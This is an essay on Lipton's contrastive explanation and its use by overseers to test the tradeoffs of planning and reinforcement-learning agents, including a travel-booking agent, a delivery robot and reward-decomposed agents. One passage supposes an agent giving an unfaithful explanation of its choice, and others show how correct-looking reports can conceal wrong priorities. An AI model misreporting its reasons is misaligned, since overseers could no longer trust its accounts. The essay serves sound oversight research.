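# Testing an AI agent's tradeoffs by asking "why this rather than that?": Lipton's account of explanation and its limits in planning with several objectives

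## Lipton's account of explanation by contrast

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". Philosophers of science have argued about such questions since the 1980s, and artificial intelligence researchers have since applied the idea to systems that must explain their decisions. It is especially relevant to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, because agents constantly give up some of one benefit to get more of another.

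An AI agent that books business travel has to get an employee to Lisbon for a meeting at three in the afternoon. It buys a £140 ticket with a short change of planes in Madrid instead of a £220 ticket for a direct flight. The employee's manager, who doesn't want the employee to miss the meeting, asks why the agent chose the connecting flight rather than the direct one. The manager is an overseer here, meaning a person or body entitled to question, correct or stop the agent. What the agent did is the fact, and the alternative the manager names is the foil. Philosophers abbreviate the question as "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil.

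A good answer would show the manager something about how the program trades money against the risk of lateness. Whether an overseer could rely on such answers as a test depends on what a good answer must contain. Much of the work on this in AI starts from the account given by the Cambridge philosopher Peter Lipton.

### Three models of "why P rather than Q?"

In his 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation*, Lipton treats explaining something as giving its causes. The speed at which a star recedes explains the red shift of its light, but the red shift does not explain the recession, even though it is excellent evidence of it. Everything has a great many causes, however, and most of them are of no use to the person asking for an explanation. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India, which a peasant attributes to the drought and a member of the World Health Organization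 attributes to the government's failure to store food. Both are right about the causes, but the peasant has in mind why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, while the WHO member has in mind why there is one in India rather than in other countries.

Lipton rejects one account of how the foil picks out the explanatory cause, which he calls the exclusion model. On this model, we explain the fact on its own and then add that, since the fact occurred, the foil could not have. This is close to the view of the philosopher Dennis Temple, who holds that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?". Lipton's counterexample concerns two men, Smith and Jones, of whom only Smith has paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis. We can explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis by pointing out that only Smith had syphilis, even though Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones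 from getting it. The exclusion model also fails when the fact does rule out the foil. If Johnson won a race, then neither Christie nor Williams won it, so on this model whatever explains why Johnson rather than Christie won must also explain why Johnson rather than Williams won. But suppose the race took place at high altitude, where Johnson and Williams run well and Christie does not. The altitude then explains why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why Johnson rather than Williams won.

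David Lewis proposed that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. For example, the invitation he received from Monash University explains why he went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford. His wish to be among good friends does not, since he also had good friends in Oxford and the wish would have helped to cause a trip there. Lewis's account is clearly better than the exclusion model. But if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. It would still meet Lewis's requirement, because it would have been a cause of his going to Monash but not of a trip to Oxford. The same problem arises if Smith and Jones both had syphilis, since Smith's syphilis caused his own paresis and would not have caused Jones's.

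One might try to save Lewis's model by applying it to kinds of cause instead of particular causes. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so the revised model rules out invitations as an explanation of why he went to Monash instead. This is right if both universities invited him, but wrong if only Monash did, because the invitation then explains why he went there rather than to Oxford.

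Lipton's own proposal, the difference model, borrows from John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Mill compared two instances that share every possible cause except one. If the effect occurs only where that one is present, the investigator may infer that it is a cause. Contrastive explanation makes a similar comparison to explain an effect already known, by looking for something that made the difference between the effect and its foil. Tim Miller's *Contrastive explanation* (2021) quotes the resulting difference condition from Lipton's 1990 paper. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite "a causal difference between ...", which consists of an event that helped to bring P about and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q".

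On Lipton's account, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if and only if Jones did not have syphilis, and the invitation from Monash explains the visit if and only if no invitation came from Oxford. Lipton considers what actually happened, whereas Lewis considers what would have caused a trip to Oxford. In the manager's case, the answer "because it was £80 cheaper" seems to meet Lipton's condition, because the low fare was a cause of the booking and the direct flight had no similarly low fare.

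### What a foil does to the question

Lipton argues that "why P?" is usually too vague to answer without a foil. Answering it means saying what would have been different beforehand if P had not happened, and there is hardly ever a definite answer to that. Johnson, for example, could have lost the race through some change in his own training or in any of the other runners. Specifying the foil, that Christie won instead, narrows the possibilities, which Lipton calls focusing.

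A foil also holds fixed whatever part of the past it shares with the fact. If we ask why there is a famine in India this year rather than in other years, we hold fixed the lack of food reserves. If we ask why there is one in India rather than in other countries that suffered drought, we hold fixed the drought. We need not know all the shared circumstances. This is why contrastive answers are useful for repairs. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete account of the causes may not help its owner, since many of them also make the car run, and removing one might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to point to the faulty part.

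The manager gets the same benefit, because naming the direct flight as the foil holds fixed that the employee is going to Lisbon, on that day and by air. But if the fault lies in something the two flights share, such as the program never having considered travel the evening before, comparing them will not reveal it, even if the answer is honest. As the foil gets closer to the fact, the answer becomes more precise but covers less of the agent's reasoning.

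### The questions Lipton left open

Lipton himself calls the difference model too simple as it stands. He asks how broadly one may describe the type of cause whose counterpart is missing, and what makes an absent event the corresponding one. (Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence is irrelevant.) He also asks whether mere absence is enough, or whether the missing event must be one that would have caused the foil. He does not try to answer these questions. The other two entries on his list describe the ordinary condition of an agent that plans.

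One of them concerns cases with several differences. Lipton observes that in real life there is seldom only one causal difference between fact and foil, and an account has to cover cases where the differences work against each other, as they do in a tradeoff. Some numbers and a third flight for the trip to Lisbon help illustrate this.

| Flight | Fare | Chance of missing the start of the meeting | Score at £5 a point | Score at £10 a point |
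|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Madrid | £140 | 12% | £200 | £260 |
| Direct | £220 | 3% | £235 | £250 |
| Change in Frankfurt | £260 | 8% | £300 | £340 |

An objective is something a planner tries to maximize or minimize, here the fare and the chance of lateness. A weight is how much one unit of an objective counts when the planner adds its objectives into a single score. If each percentage point of lateness counts for £5, the Madrid flight scores 140 + 12 × 5 = £200, which is the lowest score, so the planner chooses it. At £10 a point, it chooses the direct flight. The two flights tie at £80 ÷ 9, or about £8.89 a point, because the direct flight costs £80 more and its chance of lateness is nine points lower. The Frankfurt flight scores worse than the direct one at any weight because it costs more and is more likely to be late. A plan is Pareto-optimal when no available plan is better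 on one objective without being worse on another, so the Madrid and direct flights are Pareto-optimal and the Frankfurt flight is not. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, and this program's policy is to buy the ticket with the lowest score.

Suppose the program uses £5 a point. "Because it was cheaper" is then true and satisfies the difference condition, but it tells the manager almost nothing new, since the fare was never in doubt. The manager wants to know how much lateness the program would accept to save a given amount of money, which depends on the weight. The program applied the same weight to both flights, however, so a strict reading of the difference condition excludes the weight from the explanation, just as it excludes Lewis's wish to be among friends, because each is common to both sides.

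There is a way around this apparently serious defect. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that the answer to a contrastive question contains its own contrast, so a full explanation has the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D". For example, Adam ate the apple rather than leaving it because he was hungry rather than not hungry. Using this form, the program could answer that it chose Madrid rather than the direct flight because a point of lateness counts for £5 rather than for £8.89 or more. This answer exposes the tradeoff, and the manager can disagree with it.

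Lipton's other troublesome case is a foil that has no actual instance. A rise in temperature clearly explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there was no second thermometer in which the temperature failed to rise, so there is no second case from which a "corresponding event" could be absent. The same problem arises when a field deflects a particle from its straight path. Lipton concedes that his model works smoothly only where there are two actual instances to compare, as with Smith and Jones.

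The problem in the mercury example applies to every rejected plan. Nobody took the direct flight, so it has no history of delays and missed trams to compare with that of the trip that took place. Often we can compare the program's calculations instead. If the program scored the direct flight before rejecting it, both calculations actually took place, and we can look for the difference between them. But they are based on the program's estimates of the flights, so they don't show how the direct flight would have gone.

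### Comparing an instance with itself

Lipton regards even the comparison of Smith with Jones as second best. He writes that the experiment one would like to perform is "a comparison of an instance with itself", which here means comparing Smith with paresis to the same Smith without it. Nobody can observe that, so the investigator uses a similar actual case instead.

With software, one can come much closer. In a rerun with one change, an overseer restores the program to its earlier state, alters one element of its situation and runs it again to see whether its choice changes. Suppose the manager raises the Madrid fare a few pounds at a time and leaves everything else alone. The program still books Madrid at £170 but switches to the direct flight above £175. From this the manager can work out the weight without seeing it, provided that the program adds up its objectives as described and relies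 on the lateness figures in the table. At the switching point, the fare saving exactly offsets the extra nine points of risk, so the weight is (220 − 175) ÷ 9, or £5 per point.

However, a rerun does not quite answer the manager's question. It shows what follows from a given change, but someone who asks "why P rather than Q?" wants to know which change would have been needed to get Q, and here there are several. The program would also have booked the direct flight if its fare had been below £185, if the risk on the Madrid connection had been above 19%, or if the weight had been higher. A milder form of Lipton's vagueness therefore remains, because the manager still has to decide which of these differences is of interest. In practice, a program that involves chance may also choose differently on a second run with no change at all, and one that acts on the world may face different conditions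 by then.

### How the idea came into AI

Lipton's account reached AI research mainly through a survey, Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which covered more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that most researchers who built explainable systems had relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He drew four findings from the literature. People want explanations relative to a foil. They select one or two causes from a very long list, and their selection is biased. They find explanations that cite causes more satisfying than ones that cite probabilities. Finally, explanation is part of a conversation, in which the explainer allows for what the other person already believes.

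The survey also carried Lipton's terms "fact" and "foil" into AI. "She was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door if the foil is leaving it closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Miller found that most existing systems that took contrastive questions did not look for the difference between the two cases, and that giving two complete explanations side by side fails to use the information in the question. People also often leave the foil unstated. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was, which explains why he robbed banks rather than other places but not why he robbed at all.

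The survey's most important distinction for an overseer is between explaining a decision and justifying it. A justification gives reasons why the decision was good, but need not describe how the system reached it. Miller allows that where the aim is to win a person's trust, persuading them may in some cases matter more than giving the true cause. That may be sensible for a product designed to get users to take good advice, but someone examining an agent should guard against it.

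Miller's later paper turns the difference condition into a formal definition. It uses structural causal models, in which a set of variables describes a system and an equation for each variable fixes its value from the others. To ask "what if?", one overrides a variable and recalculates the rest. The answer to a contrastive question is then a pair of settings of the same variables, one actual and one imagined, that meets five conditions:

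1. The actual setting is at least part of a cause of the fact.
2. The foil is false in the actual situation.
3. There is some hypothetical situation, possible in the model, in which the imagined setting is at least part of a cause of the foil.
4. The two settings have no value in common. This is Lipton's difference condition.
5. The pair takes in as many variables as the other conditions allow.

Miller's example is a toy classifier that sorts arthropods by their features. A user might ask why it labeled an image a bee rather than a fly. Both have six legs and five eyes in this model, so citing either feature would violate condition 4. The explanation is that the image shows a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly would have no stinger and two wings.

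The hypothetical situation in condition 3 supplies the second instance that was missing in the mercury case, since one can override the temperature in the model and recalculate. The travel program's weight can now appear in the answer too, because setting it to £10 changes the booking. This brings Miller's version some way back towards Lewis, who also reasoned about a case in which the foil occurs. Lipton expected that adding a counterfactual element would have that effect. However, this approach requires someone to have the model. Miller wrote down every equation for the arthropods, but an overseer would not have such a convenient model of an agent built on a large neural network.

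Condition 3 also implies that if the foil is impossible in the model, there is no difference to cite, because no setting could have caused the foil. Miller accepts this. If someone asks why something infeasible did not happen, the right reply is that it was infeasible.

### Disputes about contrast

Philosophers disagree about how much explanation is contrastive. Shan reviews the positions in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*. Contrastivists such as Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel hold that every explanation has a foil, stated or not. "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" might mean "Why did it burn green rather than yellow?" or "Why did it burn rather than not burn?", and the two questions have different answers. Non-contrastivists such as Temple hold that one can always break a contrastive question down into questions without a foil. They add that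 a chemist may want to know why there was a green flame without having another colour in mind.

Lipton's main argument against breaking a contrast down into plain facts is that the contrast can be easier to explain. He once went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, since it does not explain why he went out at all. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, makes the same point with a man who repeatedly sticks a knife into his hand and, when asked why, says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. This might explain why he chose the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing his hand.

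Gijsbers concludes that a contrastive explanation is a fragment of a complete explanation that nobody can ever give in full, so the two camps disagree about little more than the word "explanation". Shan asks whether the distinction is still worth keeping if that is right. An overseer doesn't need to settle this question, but the example of the man with the knife still matters, because an agent can truthfully explain why it preferred its plan to a worse one even when the plan is indefensible. How much the explanation helps the overseer judge the plan therefore depends on who picks the foil.

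The other dispute concerns Lipton's own examples. A contrast class is the set of alternatives against which a choice is to be explained, such as the other flights on offer. Gijsbers argues in the earlier work that Smith and Jones do not form a contrast class, because both could have had paresis. The question about them is really two questions, why Smith got it rather than not and why Jones did not get it rather than getting it, and one generalisation about syphilis answers both. Gijsbers calls this a contrast of parallels. Miller draws a similar line between counterfactual questions, which ask why P happened rather than Q in the same situation, and bi-factual questions, which ask why P happened here but Q there. Aizawa (2025), in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, makes the point against Lipton with an example from laboratory science. When Hodgkin and Huxley applied the same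 voltage change to a nerve fibre with and without sodium around it, the current first flowed inward with sodium and outward without it. Both results occurred, so neither is a foil in the usual sense, and Aizawa argues that Lipton's contrastive account therefore has only limited application to experiments of this kind.

If these critics are right, as they seem to be on this point, the best support for the difference condition comes from pairs like Smith and Jones, which are unlike a choice between plans. Their criticism also helps clarify what a rerun does. The manager's original question is about one booking and a flight nobody took. After the rerun there are two actual bookings, the Madrid flight when it cost £140 and the direct flight when Madrid cost £180. The manager can now ask why the program chose differently in the two cases. Lipton's condition works as well for that question as it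 does for Smith and Jones, but the manager has to remember that it is not the original question.

### What an overseer might be testing

The question "Why the connecting flight rather than the direct one?" can serve at least three purposes, and a good result on one does not guarantee good results on the others.

The manager may want to know whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what caused the decision. Suppose the program says it chose Madrid because the fare was lower, when in fact it always buys the first ticket on the list and Madrid came first. The explanation is unfaithful, even though Madrid was cheaper and the manager might have chosen it too. A rerun with the list in a different order would show that the choice depended on the order.

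Or the manager may want to know whether the program's priorities match their own. A faithful answer can reveal that they do not, if the program counts a point of lateness at £5 and the manager would count it at £10. But a foil tests priorities only if the two sets of weights would rank it differently against the fact. If the direct flight had cost £400, Madrid would have ranked higher under both sets of weights, and the manager would have learned almost nothing about whether the priorities matched.

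Finally, the manager may want to know whether the foil was available and whether the program assessed both it and the fact correctly. If the direct flight was full, the booking reveals nothing about the program's priorities. Wrong estimates are harder to spot. A program might use the manager's weight of £10 a point but estimate the Madrid connection's risk of lateness at 6%, when the true figure is 12%. It scores Madrid at £200 and the direct flight at £250, books Madrid, and accurately reports its reasoning, that Madrid was cheaper and the extra risk did not justify the higher fare. Its booking and report look the same as those of a program that gives punctuality too little weight. Raising the Madrid fare step by step would not distinguish the two. The program would switch at £190, and a manager who assumed that it had the right lateness figures would calculate a weight of £3.33 a point,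 a third of the real one.

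## A delivery robot that defends its route against alternatives

The manager in the Lisbon example had to infer the travel program's weight by raising a fare until the booking changed. A planner could make this easier by naming an alternative to its plan and reporting what that alternative would gain and lose. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a system that does this. In its example, a mobile robot carrying a package through a building has three objectives: to arrive soon, to avoid collisions, and to keep out of areas where it would disturb people.

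The planner uses a Markov decision process (the MDP of the title), a model that lists the situations the robot may be in, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. The robot can drive to a neighbouring location or switch between full and half speed. If it passes obstacles at full speed, it may hit one, with a probability that depends on how densely they are packed. The designer supplies a formula for each objective, so the planner can calculate the expected travel time and number of collisions for a whole policy. Like the travel program, it then picks the policy with the lowest weighted sum.

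Intrusiveness is harder to express because it has no natural unit. The designer assigns penalties to private and semi-private areas so the planner can include them in the sum, but a total penalty of 7 would mean nothing to the person waiting for the package. So the robot reports how many locations it will pass at each level of intrusiveness, for instance five where it is not intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive.

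### How the robot finds a foil

Once it has a route, the system looks for one foil per objective. To find a faster foil, for example, it goes through these steps:

1. It sets a target travel time that is shorter than the chosen route's by some margin.
2. It reduces the weight on travel time almost to zero and leaves the other weights as they were.
3. It searches for the policy with the lowest sum under these new weights, among those that meet the target.
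4. It works out how this policy differs from the chosen route on every objective.

The resulting foil is Pareto-optimal. If another plan were better on one objective and no worse on the rest, it would also meet the target and have a lower sum, so the search would have returned it instead. This rules out foils like the flight through Frankfurt, which lost to the direct flight at any weight. Choosing the direct flight over that one would show nothing about the program's priorities. Because the foil must meet the target, the search can return a plan that no set of weights would choose. The search excludes policies that choose at random, which are harder to describe to a user.

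If the margin in step 1 is tiny, the foil may have almost the same consequences as the chosen route, and Sukkerd and colleagues doubt that such a comparison would help anyone understand the tradeoff. They suggest a larger margin, and they let the search fall short of the target at a penalty, provided the foil still beats the chosen route on the objective in question.

If no plan would be faster, the robot explains that its travel time is already the best possible. Otherwise it fills in a template with how much the alternative would improve some objectives and worsen others. The template ends by saying "I decided not to do that because" the improvement "is not worth" the deterioration. For example, the robot might turn down a route that would save five minutes because it would add 0.4 expected collisions per trip, or two more in every five trips.

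This answer is more useful than the travel program's "because it was cheaper", which mentions only the objective on which the chosen plan wins. The robot also states how much its route gives up. An overseer can use the gain and the loss to infer something about the weights.

### What a refusal reveals about the weights

Suppose the planner treats one expected collision as equal to w minutes of travel time. The robot's main route takes 15 minutes and has 0.4 expected collisions. The robot rejects two alternatives that are as intrusive as the main route: the short cut from the example above, and a detour that takes 10 minutes longer than the main route but has 0.2 fewer expected collisions.

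| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Score at w = 10 | Score at w = 30 | Score at w = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main route | 15 | 0.4 | 19 | 27 | 39 |
| Short cut | 10 | 0.8 | 18 | 34 | 58 |
| Detour | 25 | 0.2 | 27 | 31 | 37 |

The planner picks the route with the lowest score, so if it picks the main route over the short cut, then 15 + 0.4w ≤ 10 + 0.8w. That gives 5 ≤ 0.4w, so w is at least 12.5. If it picks the main route over the detour, then 15 + 0.4w ≤ 25 + 0.2w, so w is at most 50. The overseer could have worked out both limits from the differences between the routes alone, which are what the robot reports.

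An overseer who thinks a collision is as bad as an hour's delay has now found that they disagree with the robot's tradeoff. At that weight the detour is worth taking, because it adds 10 minutes of driving but avoids collision risk equivalent to 12 minutes of delay. An overseer who thinks a collision is only as bad as a 30-minute delay has no objection to either refusal.

Further foils can narrow the range, but only if their own rate of exchange falls inside it. If the robot also refuses a route that saves 2 minutes and adds 0.4 collisions, w must be at least 5, which the overseer already knew. But if it refuses one that takes 3 minutes longer and has 0.1 fewer collisions, w cannot be more than 30. An overseer whose own figure is 40 would have agreed with the robot about both the short cut and the detour, and would discover the disagreement only from this last foil. A search restricted to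 foils with at least 0.2 fewer collisions would have skipped it and returned the detour. A wide margin makes a foil easier to understand, but it can also hide a disagreement.

On a single map, the range of weights stops shrinking once the overseer has considered every available route. All the weights left in it lead to the same choice, so a robot with w = 15 and one with w = 28 would make this delivery in the same way. But in a building where a short cut saves 4 minutes and adds 0.2 collisions, the robot with w = 15 would take it and the other would not. To tell the two robots apart, the overseer has to find or construct a map like that.

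With three objectives there are two rates of exchange to find, and a single refusal may not determine either. Suppose the short cut also passes through two more semi-private areas, and the planner counts each of them as v minutes. The planner's refusal then shows only that 0.4w + 2v is at least 5. This holds if a collision counts for 12.5 minutes and the intrusion for nothing, and also if a collision counts for 5 minutes and each area for 1.5.

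*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies this geometry in general. Each preference between two courses of action confines the weights to one side of a flat boundary, and several preferences together can confine them to a small region. The aim is to let a person check, by asking a robot a few questions, that whatever the robot considers best is also best by the person's standards. The person only needs to find out whether the robot's weights lie in the region where its choices are right, not what the exact weights are.

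Such a test can be very short. In a small grid world with an island surrounded by water, two questions were enough: whether the robot would rather reach its goal than cross more land, and whether it would rather cross land than water. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues classified every set of weights correctly with one six-question test, selected from 100 preferences of a simulated user. A pilot version with real people's preferences was right 72% of the time. The exact guarantees hold only if the robot chooses what is best by its own weights, and the robot and the person describe outcomes in terms of the same objectives.

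Foils turn the delivery robot's weights into choices that people can compare with their own. Few people could judge whether 3.2 is a reasonable weight for a unit of intrusiveness, but most could say whether they would accept two more trips past someone's office door to save a minute. For travel time and collisions, it would be quicker for the robot to print the weights, which its designer knows, than to give foils.

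### Could people spot a robot with the wrong priorities?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped people to judge the robot's plans. They recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and discarded the data of seven who gave invalid answers. Each of the remaining 99 received a cost profile, which priced each objective in dollars, such as $1 per second of travel time. For each of three building maps, they judged whether the robot's proposed route was the best available at those prices. The 16 cost profiles, with three maps each, made 48 different questions, and the participants gave 297 answers in all.

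In half of the scenarios, the robot planned with the participant's own prices, so its route was the best one. In the other half, it planned with randomly chosen prices that did not match the participant's. All participants saw the route on the map, with its estimated travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw the robot's explanations, which compared the route with one to three alternatives.

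The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high for participants who saw explanations (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so this does not mean that people were 3.8 times as likely to be right, although the paper's discussion puts it that way. The published coefficients can be converted into approximate probabilities. The logarithm of the odds was 0.75 for a participant who saw no explanations and shared the robot's priorities. Explanations added 1.34 to this figure, and a mismatch in priorities subtracted 1.01. If the total is x, the probability of a correct judgement is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x).

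| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot shares the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot has different priorities | 44% | 75% |

These figures are for a typical participant and a typical question. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so without explanations people did no better than guessing when the robot had the wrong priorities. The explanations helped a good deal, but people still approved about a quarter of the wrong routes. Without explanations, their confidence averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 whether or not the robot shared their priorities. An overseer therefore can't rely on feeling doubtful when something is wrong.

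### What the study made easy

The participants worked under favourable conditions. The system filled in the explanation template with the same figures that the planner had used to choose the route, so the participants did not have to ask whether the stated reasons were the real ones. They also did not have to check the estimates, although an error in the designer's formulas would distort both the route and the explanation, just as a wrong lateness figure would in the travel program.

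The system also chose its own foils, using the robot's weights. When it looks for a faster route, it changes only the weight on travel time and still trades collisions against intrusiveness at the robot's rate. If that rate is wrong, the participant's preferred route may not be among the alternatives. A participant could evaluate every alternative correctly, find that the robot's route was the best of them, and still be wrong to approve it. Sukkerd and colleagues suggest that the target in step 1 might come from a user's question instead, and other planners let the overseer propose the whole foil.

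Finally, participants had exact priorities and could use a calculator. They had passed a test on applying a cost profile, and they had to work out the total cost of each route. Those with explanations mostly had to calculate the cost of a few alternatives and see whether one was cheaper, whereas the others had to search the map for a better route themselves. This resembles the work of an inspector who checks a robot against a written policy. But a real manager rarely knows how many minutes a collision is worth. They would have to judge whether the robot's refusal of an alternative seemed reasonable, and the study did not test how well people do that.

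### Explaining single actions in trained agents

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning instead of searching a model for the best plan. They try actions, receive numerical rewards and gradually adjust their policy to collect more. Such an agent often estimates, for each action in each situation, the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The estimate is a single number, so we can't tell from it why one action is better than another. An agent in a racing game, for example, may swerve to take a shorter line to the finish or to avoid an obstacle.

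Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed that agents keep a separate estimate for each kind of reward and choose actions by the total (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, 2019). Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and placed reward decomposition among the methods that explain a single action (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), whereas the delivery robot defends an entire route.

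Suppose the delivery robot had learned its policy in this way and turned left at a junction instead of going straight on. It might estimate that turning left is better by 4 points on collisions, 3 on intrusiveness and 1 on battery use, but worse by 5 on time and 1 on opening doors, which puts turning left 2 points ahead overall. To keep the explanation short, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. The disadvantages total 6 points, so collisions alone are not enough, but collisions and intrusiveness make 7. The explanation also includes the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why both advantages were needed. Here that is time alone, since its 5 points outweigh the 4 for collisions. The robot would answer that it turned left because fewer collisions and less intrusion outweighed the extra time, leaving out the battery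 and the doors.

The foil is much smaller than in route planning, since the robot makes one different turn and then returns to its usual policy. The points also combine two quantities that the delivery robot's template keeps separate, the expected number of collisions and the weight given to each one. Four points for collisions could come from 0.4 expected collisions at 10 points each or from 0.04 at 100 points each. An overseer who knows the reward for each event can separate the two, but one who sees only the points can't tell whether the robot avoids the corridor because a collision is likely there or because it gives collisions a lot of weight.

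Even so, the split estimates can reveal priorities that nobody intended. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, with a reward of 100 points for a safe landing and a penalty of 100 for a crash. To help the agents learn, the simulation also gave smaller rewards for actions such as approaching the landing pad and slowing down. These smaller rewards drove almost all of the decisions. Even close to the pad, the prospect of a crash had hardly any effect on whether the agent fired its main engine or did nothing. The agent landed safely, so an observer would have had no reason to suspect this from its landings.

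The training method matters too. The earlier Hybrid Reward Architecture trains each estimate as if the agent would pursue only that kind of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world that contained gold bars and a treasure chest, where taking the treasure ended the game. When the agent stood directly below the treasure, it should have moved up, but it moved right into a wall and stayed there until time ran out. Its gold estimate was based on going to get the gold, and its treasure estimate was based on staying to take the treasure. Together, the two estimates made any move that kept the game going look better than taking the treasure at once.

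If someone asked this agent why it moved right rather than up, it would cite the extra gold. The answer would be faithful, because the agent did choose by adding up those estimates, but the agent would never collect the gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this by training every estimate to assume that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They prove that the estimates then converge to the right values in worlds small enough for the agent to store every estimate in a table.

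Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities from bar charts of the split estimates. They used the Hybrid Reward Architecture, so the bars may not have been accurate forecasts. In one study, 127 participants judged agents driving on a simulated motorway, and in another, 159 judged agents playing Pacman. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent put first or whether it was indifferent. The bar charts significantly improved their answers in both studies.

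However, the charts worked poorly when an agent's priorities were close together. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants were right about its priorities 44% of the time when they saw charts for randomly sampled situations, and 55% of the time when a program had picked the situations as important. For a Pacman agent that valued hunting ghosts only slightly more than eating ordinary pills, the figures were 20% and 31%.

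The Pacman charts showed only the action that the agent took, so participants had no foil to compare it with. They could still often tell from the tallest bar which reward mattered most. People may be able to identify an agent's top priority without a contrast, but they need one to see how much of one reward it would give up for another. Inferring priorities directly from weights can also be misleading. The Pacman agent with equal weights on every kind of reward mostly pursued ordinary pills, which give the smallest reward, because the maze is full of them.

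A trained agent can also use the delivery robot's style of explanation. *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation* (Zhan and Cao, 2019) applied a similar template, including the judgment that a gain is not worth the loss, to a simulated robot with several objectives. One sample sentence reads "the expected alive bonus is 150", where the alive bonus is a reward for staying upright. Someone who can say how much a minute's delay matters would have trouble doing the same for a point of alive bonus, so this robot's refusals of alternatives are harder to judge, even though they have the same form as the delivery robot's.

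### Removing a behaviour and training again

In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to find out which of an agent's behaviours produce its balance between objectives. They study agents that receive their priorities as an input. For instance, a setting of (0.5, 0.5) gives speed and energy saving equal weight for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. TREX records the agent at a given setting, cuts the recordings into segments of 20 steps and sorts similar segments into groups. It then trains one imitator on all the recordings and others with one group left out each time. If leaving out a group makes the imitator faster but less economical, the behaviour in that group was giving up speed to save energy.

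At (0.5, 0.5), leaving out one group raised HalfCheetah's speed score by 34% and lowered its energy-saving score by 15%. Images of the robot show that this group consists of short, slow hops. Leaving out a group of long, fast strides had the opposite effect, with speed down 29% and energy saving up 11%. (The paper's discussion reverses the result for the hops, but its table of results and its description of the images agree.)

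Like a rerun with one change, this provides two actual cases to compare under Lipton's difference condition, because both imitators ran and only one had learned from the hops. But the comparison concerns the agent's overall balance and does not explain why the agent hopped at a particular moment.

It also describes the imitators, which may differ from the original agent. For a simulated swimmer with a quarter of the weight on speed, the full imitator scored 36% higher on speed than the original agent. When Rajapakse and colleagues left out a group, the imitator's speed score never changed by more than 28%, so the copying error was larger than any effect they measured at that setting.

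When three-quarters of the weight was on speed, leaving out any one group made little difference to either HalfCheetah or the swimmer. It may be that no single behaviour mattered much, or that the remaining groups could make up for the missing one. Removing one group at a time cannot show which explanation is right, and each removal requires another round of training. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) instead fits a statistical model that predicts an agent's performance from the set of recordings in its training data. The model allows for recordings that reinforce or cancel out each other's effects. Its estimates of how much each recording matters correlated 50% better with the results of actually leaving recordings out than the estimates from earlier methods did.

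The HalfCheetah scores also show that the reasoning about refused routes does not carry over directly to trained agents. At equal weights, the full imitator averages (1,781 + 2,129) ÷ 2 = 1,955 points, while the imitator that never saw the hops averages (2,387 + 1,813) ÷ 2 = 2,100, so the full imitator would have done better by its assigned priorities without the hops. An overseer who compared the two and assumed that the full imitator had made the best choice by its own weights would conclude that it valued a point of energy saving at least 1.9 times as much as a point of speed. In fact, it was given equal weights and had not learned the best way to act on them.

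## Planners that answer an alternative the overseer proposes

The delivery robot used its own weights to find foils, so the route its overseer would have preferred might never appear in the comparison. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets the user name the foil. The system turns "why A rather than B?" into a constraint, reruns the same planner under that constraint, and shows the new plan beside the original.

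Their main example is a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry, and six shelves arranged in a ring. The robots have to take one pallet to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Only one robot fits at a shelf at a time. A shelf must be set up before it can hold a pallet, and a robot can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. The only objective is to finish as soon as possible.

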